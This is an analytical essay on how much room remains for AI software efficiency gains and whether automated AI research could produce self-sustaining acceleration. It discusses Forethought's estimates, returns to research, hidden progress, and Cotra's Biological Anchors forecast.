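The genome can't supply much knowledge directly, though. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that it could hold at most about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, while the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between cells, so the genome can't specify each connection. It can specify a good learning method, but that makes evolution more like designing a neural network than training it. Studies of efficiency don't count the computation researchers used to discover an algorithm, so by the same standard they shouldn't count evolution's search. The objection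 is stronger as a warning that an equally good method might be very hard to find.

A more serious problem is that people and language models learn different things. A model like Grok 4 can answer questions on more subjects and in more languages than any person, while a 30-year-old can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and has learned much about people from living among them. Because the results differ, the factor of 500 isn't an efficiency gain.

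The brain may also use its computing power inefficiently on abstract tasks. Slate Star Codex compares it to a powerful gaming computer locked to run only Minecraft. A child who needs a calculator builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations per second however fast the machine is. Similarly, catching a ball takes rapid and complicated calculation, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. If human chess or mathematics works like the Minecraft calculator, a program designed for those tasks could match people with far less computation than the brain uses, and the comparison with the brain would understate how much software can still improve.

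### Could anything be much better than a brain?

At most, the brain proves that a certain level of efficiency is possible. It doesn't prove that nothing better is.

Some people think human intelligence may be close to a limit. One commenter on the Slate Star Codex essay argued that many activities leave little room to improve on the best humans. A machine might cook 10 or 20 percent better, but no amount of intelligence would let it win every game of noughts and crosses. The commenter accepted that machines might become much faster and have perfect memories, but doubted that anything would be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond a mouse.

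Another commenter replied that even if a limit exists, there is no reason to expect humans to be near it. Evolution works by small steps and with few materials. The fastest land animals run at about 120 kilometres an hour, which an ordinary car can exceed. And if humans had never evolved, chimpanzees could have taken themselves for the limit of intelligence. The reply is persuasive about the limits of evolution, but cars are faster than animals largely because they have engines and fuel, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much better a mind could be on the same hardware.

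Commenters in *What To Do* discussed a related view, which they attributed to the novelist Greg Egan, that all minds face the same basic computing bottlenecks. In theory, any general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Gwern objects that real minds have limited amounts of both. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might work out how human civilisation functions, but no such ant exists. Two minds that can in principle compute the same things may need vastly different amounts of computation to do so. The room left for improving algorithms is measured by this difference in computation.

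### Forethought's estimate

Forethought estimates that once AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company, software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching "effective limits". That is a factor of between a million and 10 quadrillion.

Forethought first assumes that training the future AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP and that a human's learning takes 10²⁴, a difference of 4 orders of magnitude. Because both figures are uncertain, it widens this to a range of 2 to 6. It then estimates how much better than a human a learner could be by multiplying the following gains.

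| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Going beyond the best human brains | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 |

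The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowered the high end from 14 to 10 because it seemed extreme and might count some gains twice. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first part gives a total of 6 to 16.

The range for the amount of data is by far the widest. It is based on the Chinchilla rule, which suggests training a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Forethought treats the brain's 10¹⁴ connections as parameters and counts one data point per second, or 10⁹ over 30 years. By the Chinchilla rule, the brain gets about 2 million times too little data for its size. A much smaller network trained on much more data could match the brain's performance with perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation.

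But nobody knows whether a rule for language models applies to brains, as Forethought acknowledges. Counting experience as one piece of data per second is also arbitrary, since a second of sight and sound carries far more information than a typical token of text. Without this factor, the gain over human learning would be about 3 to 9 orders of magnitude instead of 4 to 14.

Some of the other gains have more concrete reasons. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each connection changes only in response to nearby activity, whereas a training program can adjust all of a network's parameters together to reduce one overall error. A human expert also spends at most about 8 hours a day on focused, relevant learning. These reasons are much better evidence that each gain exists than of how large it is. Computer chips have constraints too, and evolution shaped the brain's hardware and software to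 work together, while programmers working with existing chips can change only the software.

How much intelligence could improve beyond the best human brains is especially hard to judge. Forethought suggests that combining the best mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. Slate Star Codex mentions a much higher estimate by the physicist Stephen Hsu, who calculated that genetic engineering could produce an IQ of about 1,000. Commenters there objected that the effects of many genes might not keep adding up so far outside the normal range, although one replied that breeders have often shifted other traits by 30 standard deviations.

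Katja Grace, quoted in the essay, gives a reason to be cautious about both figures. People may differ in intelligence largely because they carry different harmful mutations. The fact that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse doesn't mean that adding a random part will improve it. If she is right, removing harmful mutations could produce a very capable person, but we could infer little from human variation about how much more capable a redesigned brain could be.

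Multiplying seven guesses is also risky because overlapping gains don't multiply, as Patel and Han's experiment showed. Forethought divides its high estimate by 10,000 to correct for double counting, but it chose that number by judgement rather than calculation.

Forethought also says its estimate concerns how much more capable a system could become with the same training computation, rather than how far that computation could fall for the same capability. The distinction matters a lot at this scale. If human learning could take 10 orders of magnitude less computation, an expert's whole education would take 10¹⁴ FLOP, which the brain is estimated to perform in a tenth of a second. Forethought doesn't predict such a reduction, but its argument about the amount of data is about getting the same performance from less computation. Adding that gain to a range for greater capability therefore requires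 assuming that the two kinds of gain are about equally large.

Forethought puts the distance from a future AI's software to the limits at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The distance from today's software should be larger if software improves before that AI arrives. Forethought calls the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty and notes that the gains would be much larger than any on record. In Epoch AI's data, the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and Forethought knew of no example that was much bigger. Forethought's research note on physical limits gives 12 orders of magnitude, which is within the range, but two estimates from one organisation only weakly confirm each other.

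In Forethought's model, the distance to the limit affects when software progress slows as well as where it stops. Returns to software research start at 1.2, Forethought's median estimate, and fall steadily to zero at the limit. Progress begins to slow when returns drop below 1, which happens a sixth of the way there. That is after 1 order of magnitude if the limit is 6 away and after about 2.7 if it is 16 away. The starting value also depends partly on a guess about the limit, because Forethought reduced it from 1.7 on the assumption that software was about 10 orders of magnitude from its limit and would get closer by 2030.

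## How much should overlooked software progress change the estimate of remaining room?

Someone who learns that software has improved more than they thought might conclude that less room remains, or more, or the same amount as before. Each conclusion is right for some way of estimating the room. The arithmetic is simplest in orders of magnitude, because gains that multiply then simply add up:

remaining room = distance from the starting point to the limit − gains since the starting point

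Take a field in which the published record shows software gains of 3 orders of magnitude, while another 2 went unrecorded.

### Three cases

If a proof fixes the limit at 10 orders of magnitude from the starting point, and the record shows 3 orders of progress but misses another 2, then 5 remain rather than 7. In matrix multiplication, for example, algorithms for 1,000-by-1,000 matrices can now improve by at most 13-fold, ignoring constant factors. Someone who knew of Strassen's method but nothing later would put that limit at 264-fold.

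Overlooked software progress doesn't change an estimate that starts from today's systems. Planners have found a world tour within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length, and that gap is the same however much software improved along the way. Likewise, any secret methods xAI used have already affected Grok 4's capability and the computation it needed, so they don't change how it compares with a human learner. Unreleased software can change the estimate, though. If a company has privately made its software 3 times as efficient as anything released, the room above the best existing software is a third of what outsiders think.

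Nobody knows the limit of intelligence, so people often estimate it from the trend. A crude rule assumes that the field is about halfway to the limit, though nothing in the record supports choosing halfway. The remaining room would then equal the gains so far, and learning about the hidden gains would raise the estimate of that room from 3 orders of magnitude to 5. The claim that overlooked progress should make us expect more progress relies on this reasoning.

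A better method is to check whether the gains are shrinking, and the answer depends on when the hidden gains happened. In the invented example below, the recorded gains are 4 orders of magnitude in the first decade, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. If each later decade brings half as much as the one before, future gains are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, for a total of 1 order of magnitude. The other rows apply the same method to the true gains.

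| Hidden gains | True gains by decade | Estimated room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Half of the gains in every decade | 8, 4, 2 | 2 |
| Mostly in the first decade | 9, 3, 1 | 0.5 |
| Mostly in recent decades | 4, 3, 2.25 | 6.75 |

Hidden gains in the first decade lower the estimate of remaining room, because they make the slowdown look steeper. Recent hidden gains raise it a lot, because they suggest that progress has hardly slowed. AI companies have become more secretive lately, so the last row seems the most relevant to AI. But it is the most relevant only if the record misses the gains companies keep secret, and some ways of measuring progress include those gains.

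### Counting ideas or comparing systems

Comparing whole systems includes the gains from secret methods, which a count of published ideas misses, but it works only if the training computation is known. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and two years later matches its performance with 10²⁴, a tenfold gain. Outsiders who think the second model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP will estimate a gain of only about 3.3 times, while those who think it took 3 × 10²³ will estimate about 33 times. Outside estimates of training computation are uncertain for models since 2024, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks AI companies to publish the figures.

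Most of the yearly rates in this debate, including the estimates of 3-fold to 10-fold a year for language models, come from comparing whole systems, so they already include gains from secret methods. Adding an allowance for those methods would count the same gains twice. The allowance belongs only in estimates that add up known inventions, such as the attempt to explain progress through the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Someone who credits AI's progress entirely to hardware should therefore change their mind a good deal, while someone who already uses the published rates has much less to correct.

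Comparing whole systems can also overstate how fast software improves on fixed hardware, because some algorithms help more as computation grows. In its notes on such algorithms, Forethought compares two estimates of the gain between 2017 and 2025. With the growth in computation that actually took place, the gain is 21,400-fold, or a doubling every 7 months. With computation held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it is 155-fold, or a doubling every 13 months. The larger figure depends on a long extrapolation from small models, but projections of what software could do on a fixed stock of chips should in any case use a figure like the smaller one.

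Forethought points out that scale could also be a reason to expect more room. With each increase in computation, a new set of algorithms that nobody could test before may become useful, and these sets may differ greatly in size. An AI industry that stopped buying chips once training runs reached 10³² FLOP might find many more improvements than today's researchers can. This possibility mainly makes the past trend a poorer guide, and it gives no particular reason to think that the next set is larger than the last.

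### Returns to software research

Software progress may speed up or slow down on the way to the limit, depending on the returns to software research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. These returns can be high or low whether little or much room is left.

Forethought uses a simplified model, in which AI systems do all the research, to explain why returns of 1 are the threshold. At first, the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last.

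| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, twice as many researchers can't keep up, and progress slows. If it takes twice as many papers, the pace stays the same. If it takes 1.5 times as many, each doubling is quicker than the one before. The doubling times in the bottom row never add up to more than 8 months, however many there are, so the model implies infinite progress within 8 months. In reality, returns would fall as software approached its limit.

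Progress can be fast even when returns are below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes a month and returns are 0.7, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After about ten months, software has improved 32-fold, even though each doubling took longer than the last. With returns of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Researchers can estimate returns from past growth. If research inputs and software efficiency both grow steadily, cumulative research grows at the same rate as yearly research, and

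returns = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Both growth rates are in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Tadepalli, an economist at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that research inputs grow by 0.86 log points a year, based on staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Software therefore also has to improve about 2.4-fold a year for returns to reach 1. The table divides several estimates of software progress by 0.86.

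| Estimate of software progress | Yearly factor | Log points | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Tadepalli's combined estimate | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Pre-training of language models | 3 | 1.10 | 1.3 |
| Anson Ho's judgement for all training | 10 | 2.30 | 2.7 |

These rates measure different things. The speedrun rate is for one small model trained to a fixed loss. Tadepalli's estimate gives half its weight to how much compute models need to run, because reducing that lets the same chips support more AI researchers. Ho's figure includes post-training and is a personal judgement. We can't determine from the table which value of returns is correct, but the choice of measure is enough to move the answer from well below the threshold to well above it.

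Overlooked software progress should change the estimate of remaining room only if it changes the growth rate. If researchers had missed half of the doublings, returns of 0.55 would really be 1.1, but it would make no difference if they had always underestimated the level of software by the same factor.

Overlooked research effort pushes the estimate the other way. Companies spend heavily on computation for experiments, which a count of staff leaves out. Tadepalli gives an alternative figure for growth in research effort that includes this computation, 1.15 log points a year, which would lower returns from 1.07 to 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of this computation goes to running AI systems rather than training them.

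### What the assumption did to forecasts

The best-known forecast that depends on software progress is probably Ajeya Cotra's. In 2020 Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone would build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes her method. She estimated how much computation the brain performs, then how much it would take to train a neural network of similar power with 2020 methods. The answer was enormous, so she adjusted it for future progress in algorithms.

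Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the training computation needed every two to three years. OpenAI had just measured a halving time of 16 months for image recognition. According to Epoch AI, she chose a slower rate partly because developers aim at benchmarks, so benchmark gains may overstate general progress. Most later estimates of the halving time for language models are under eight months.

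To see how much such an assumption can matter, suppose the first transformative AI would need a billion times as much computation as any developer can afford today, and the amount developers can afford doubles every year.

| Software progress | Years until a developer can afford it |
|---|---|
| Computation needed halves every 2.5 years | 21 |
| 3-fold a year | 12 |
| 10-fold a year | 7 |

Past software gains that were overlooked don't directly change this forecast, because it starts from what training would take with today's methods. But overlooking them made the estimated rate of future software progress too low.

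Ho says in Epoch AI's essay that Cotra's median date of around 2050 may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress. He credits the point to Scott Alexander. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports a 2025 review in which John Crox found that both Cotra and the researcher Tom Davidson had underestimated yearly growth in effective compute. That growth also includes bigger budgets and cheaper chips, so not all of the error came from underestimating software progress.

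The same essay says that later calculations moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Those ten years seem to come mainly from accounting for AI speeding up research rather than from correcting the software rate, since Alexander adds that this speedup has barely begun and that even 2043 now feels late. The shift therefore isn't a clean test of the claim that software explains a delay of more than a decade, though the invented example suggests that the claim is plausible.

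A commenter at Astral Codex Ten doubted that the rate of algorithmic progress mattered so much, and suggested that social pressure may have more or less settled the forecast's conclusion in advance. If so, forecasters given a better figure for algorithms would have adjusted some other number until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter didn't know which explanation was closer to the truth, and there is no obvious way to find out. But the same thing could happen in any forecast with many adjustable numbers, including estimates of remaining room.

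An earlier date for human-level AI is also weak evidence about the limit, because the computation needed to reach human level could fall quickly even if very little improvement were possible beyond it.

### Would progress sustain itself?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought think software progress could plausibly accelerate on fixed hardware once AI can do all AI research. They collected estimates of returns from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

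| Field | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| SAT solving | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the weakest. It comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28 percent a year on large problems by growth of about 7 percent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, and few of those programmers and graduates were looking for better algorithms. SAT solving is also known for fast progress, so it may not be typical. For language models, which matter most here, Tadepalli lists an estimate of 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21).

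Eth and Davidson thought these figures left out some gains from post-training and new capabilities, and guessed that returns were between 1 and 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computation for experiments, which AI researchers on fixed hardware would not have. The threshold of 1 is a factor of 2 from either end of that range.

They also gave reasons why a fixed stock of chips might not slow AI researchers much. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

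Small experiments can mislead, though. In the retest of optimisers, the advantage of the new methods shrank as the models grew. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. If AI researchers need large experiments to tell which ideas will scale, having millions of these researchers may not help much.

Training runs that last for months are another possible obstacle to an acceleration. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If software became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut the training time to a third and still use the equivalent of 10 times as much computation. If every run were shorter than the last, training would delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

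### Ho's objection

Ho thinks that correcting earlier studies pushes the answer in both directions. Many of them assumed that software improved threefold a year, but he now thinks the rate is closer to tenfold. Because returns depend on the logarithm of the yearly factor, this change would roughly double the estimated returns (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1), not raise them several-fold as he writes. Doubling would still raise an estimate of 0.5 to 1.

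Ho objects that these studies credit research effort with gains that partly came from larger training runs. If the Transformer's advantage grew mostly because developers kept increasing computation, adding researchers while hardware stayed fixed couldn't repeat that growth. The researchers would need new algorithms that helped a lot at the existing scale. Ho suspects these are hard to find, since otherwise people would probably have found them already. But he concedes that better data might avoid the problem, and that very capable AIs might find algorithms that people haven't.

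Ho leans against a runaway acceleration, though he doesn't think the bottleneck rules it out. He informally forecasts a substantial chance, about 15 percent, that software will improve a hundred-thousandfold in a year.

Phil Trammell raises another objection in a July 2026 report published by Epoch AI. He argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay an explosion after research is fully automated. Even with millions of automated researchers, progress depends on how well they can divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. In the simplified model with AI researchers writing papers, two researchers would then produce less than twice as much useful work as one.

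### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli argues that for acceleration to continue, AI systems must become both more efficient and able to do a larger share of research tasks, and both must happen quickly enough. Suppose every task is essential and AI does 90 percent of them at no cost. The human staff can then concentrate on the other 10 percent, and research speeds up at most tenfold. Making AI more efficient at the tasks it already does doesn't raise that limit. But if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips provide the same amount of AI labour, spread over more work.

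To estimate capability, he used tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They measure the length of task that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. From the spread of task lengths, he estimated that each doubling of this length lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He calculated returns on capability of 3.45, well above the threshold. The evidence for such a large figure is weak, because the tail of the distribution comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours.

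Returns on efficiency were 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values at random from the plausible ranges of the inputs, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. It is more informative that the result depends strongly on how fast efficiency improves. Acceleration occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24 percent.

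The rate he used is an average of four quite different estimates.

| Source | Log points a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running models | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Pre-training of language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The last figure leaves out the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Dropping that figure and keeping the other weights in the same proportions would give an average of 1.08 and returns of about 1.26. Using only that figure would give returns of about 0.1. Ho's objection is a reason to take the low figure seriously, but a new scale-dependent algorithm would still give some gain on fixed hardware when researchers first adopted it, so 0.1 is probably too pessimistic.

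The model also leaves out the computation needed for experiments, one of the main possible bottlenecks. It cannot represent full automation either, because it always includes some tasks that only people can do.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves itself strongly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They multiply the returns to research by how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and by how much gains in software efficiency add to capability. The product is the strength of the feedback, and acceleration sustains itself if it is above 1.

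They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, the feedback needs each extra point to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The feedback would then have about three-fifths of the strength it needs, though they see evidence that it's growing.

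This doesn't contradict Forethought. Eth and Davidson consider what would happen after AI takes over all the research, whereas the 9 percent figure is for a period when people still do much of it. Feedback could be too weak today but strong enough after full automation.

Overlooked software progress could change this calculation too. If returns to research were twice as high as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall from 15 percent to about 7, and the estimated 9 percent would be enough. But if the extra efficiency had been there all along, it produced only the rise in capability already observed, so each doubling of efficiency added less capability than people thought. The two corrections could cancel out, so finding hidden efficiency gains doesn't necessarily make self-sustaining acceleration more likely.

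In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine contributors, describe its calibration as very loose and a first draft. They write that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They consider several possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

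A period of rapid software progress could also be short. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of a system, and then the other parts hold back further progress. If two parts of a training process each use half of the computation, making one of them a thousand times more efficient cuts the total by slightly less than half. Some parts also have little room for improvement, such as how fully a program uses its chip.
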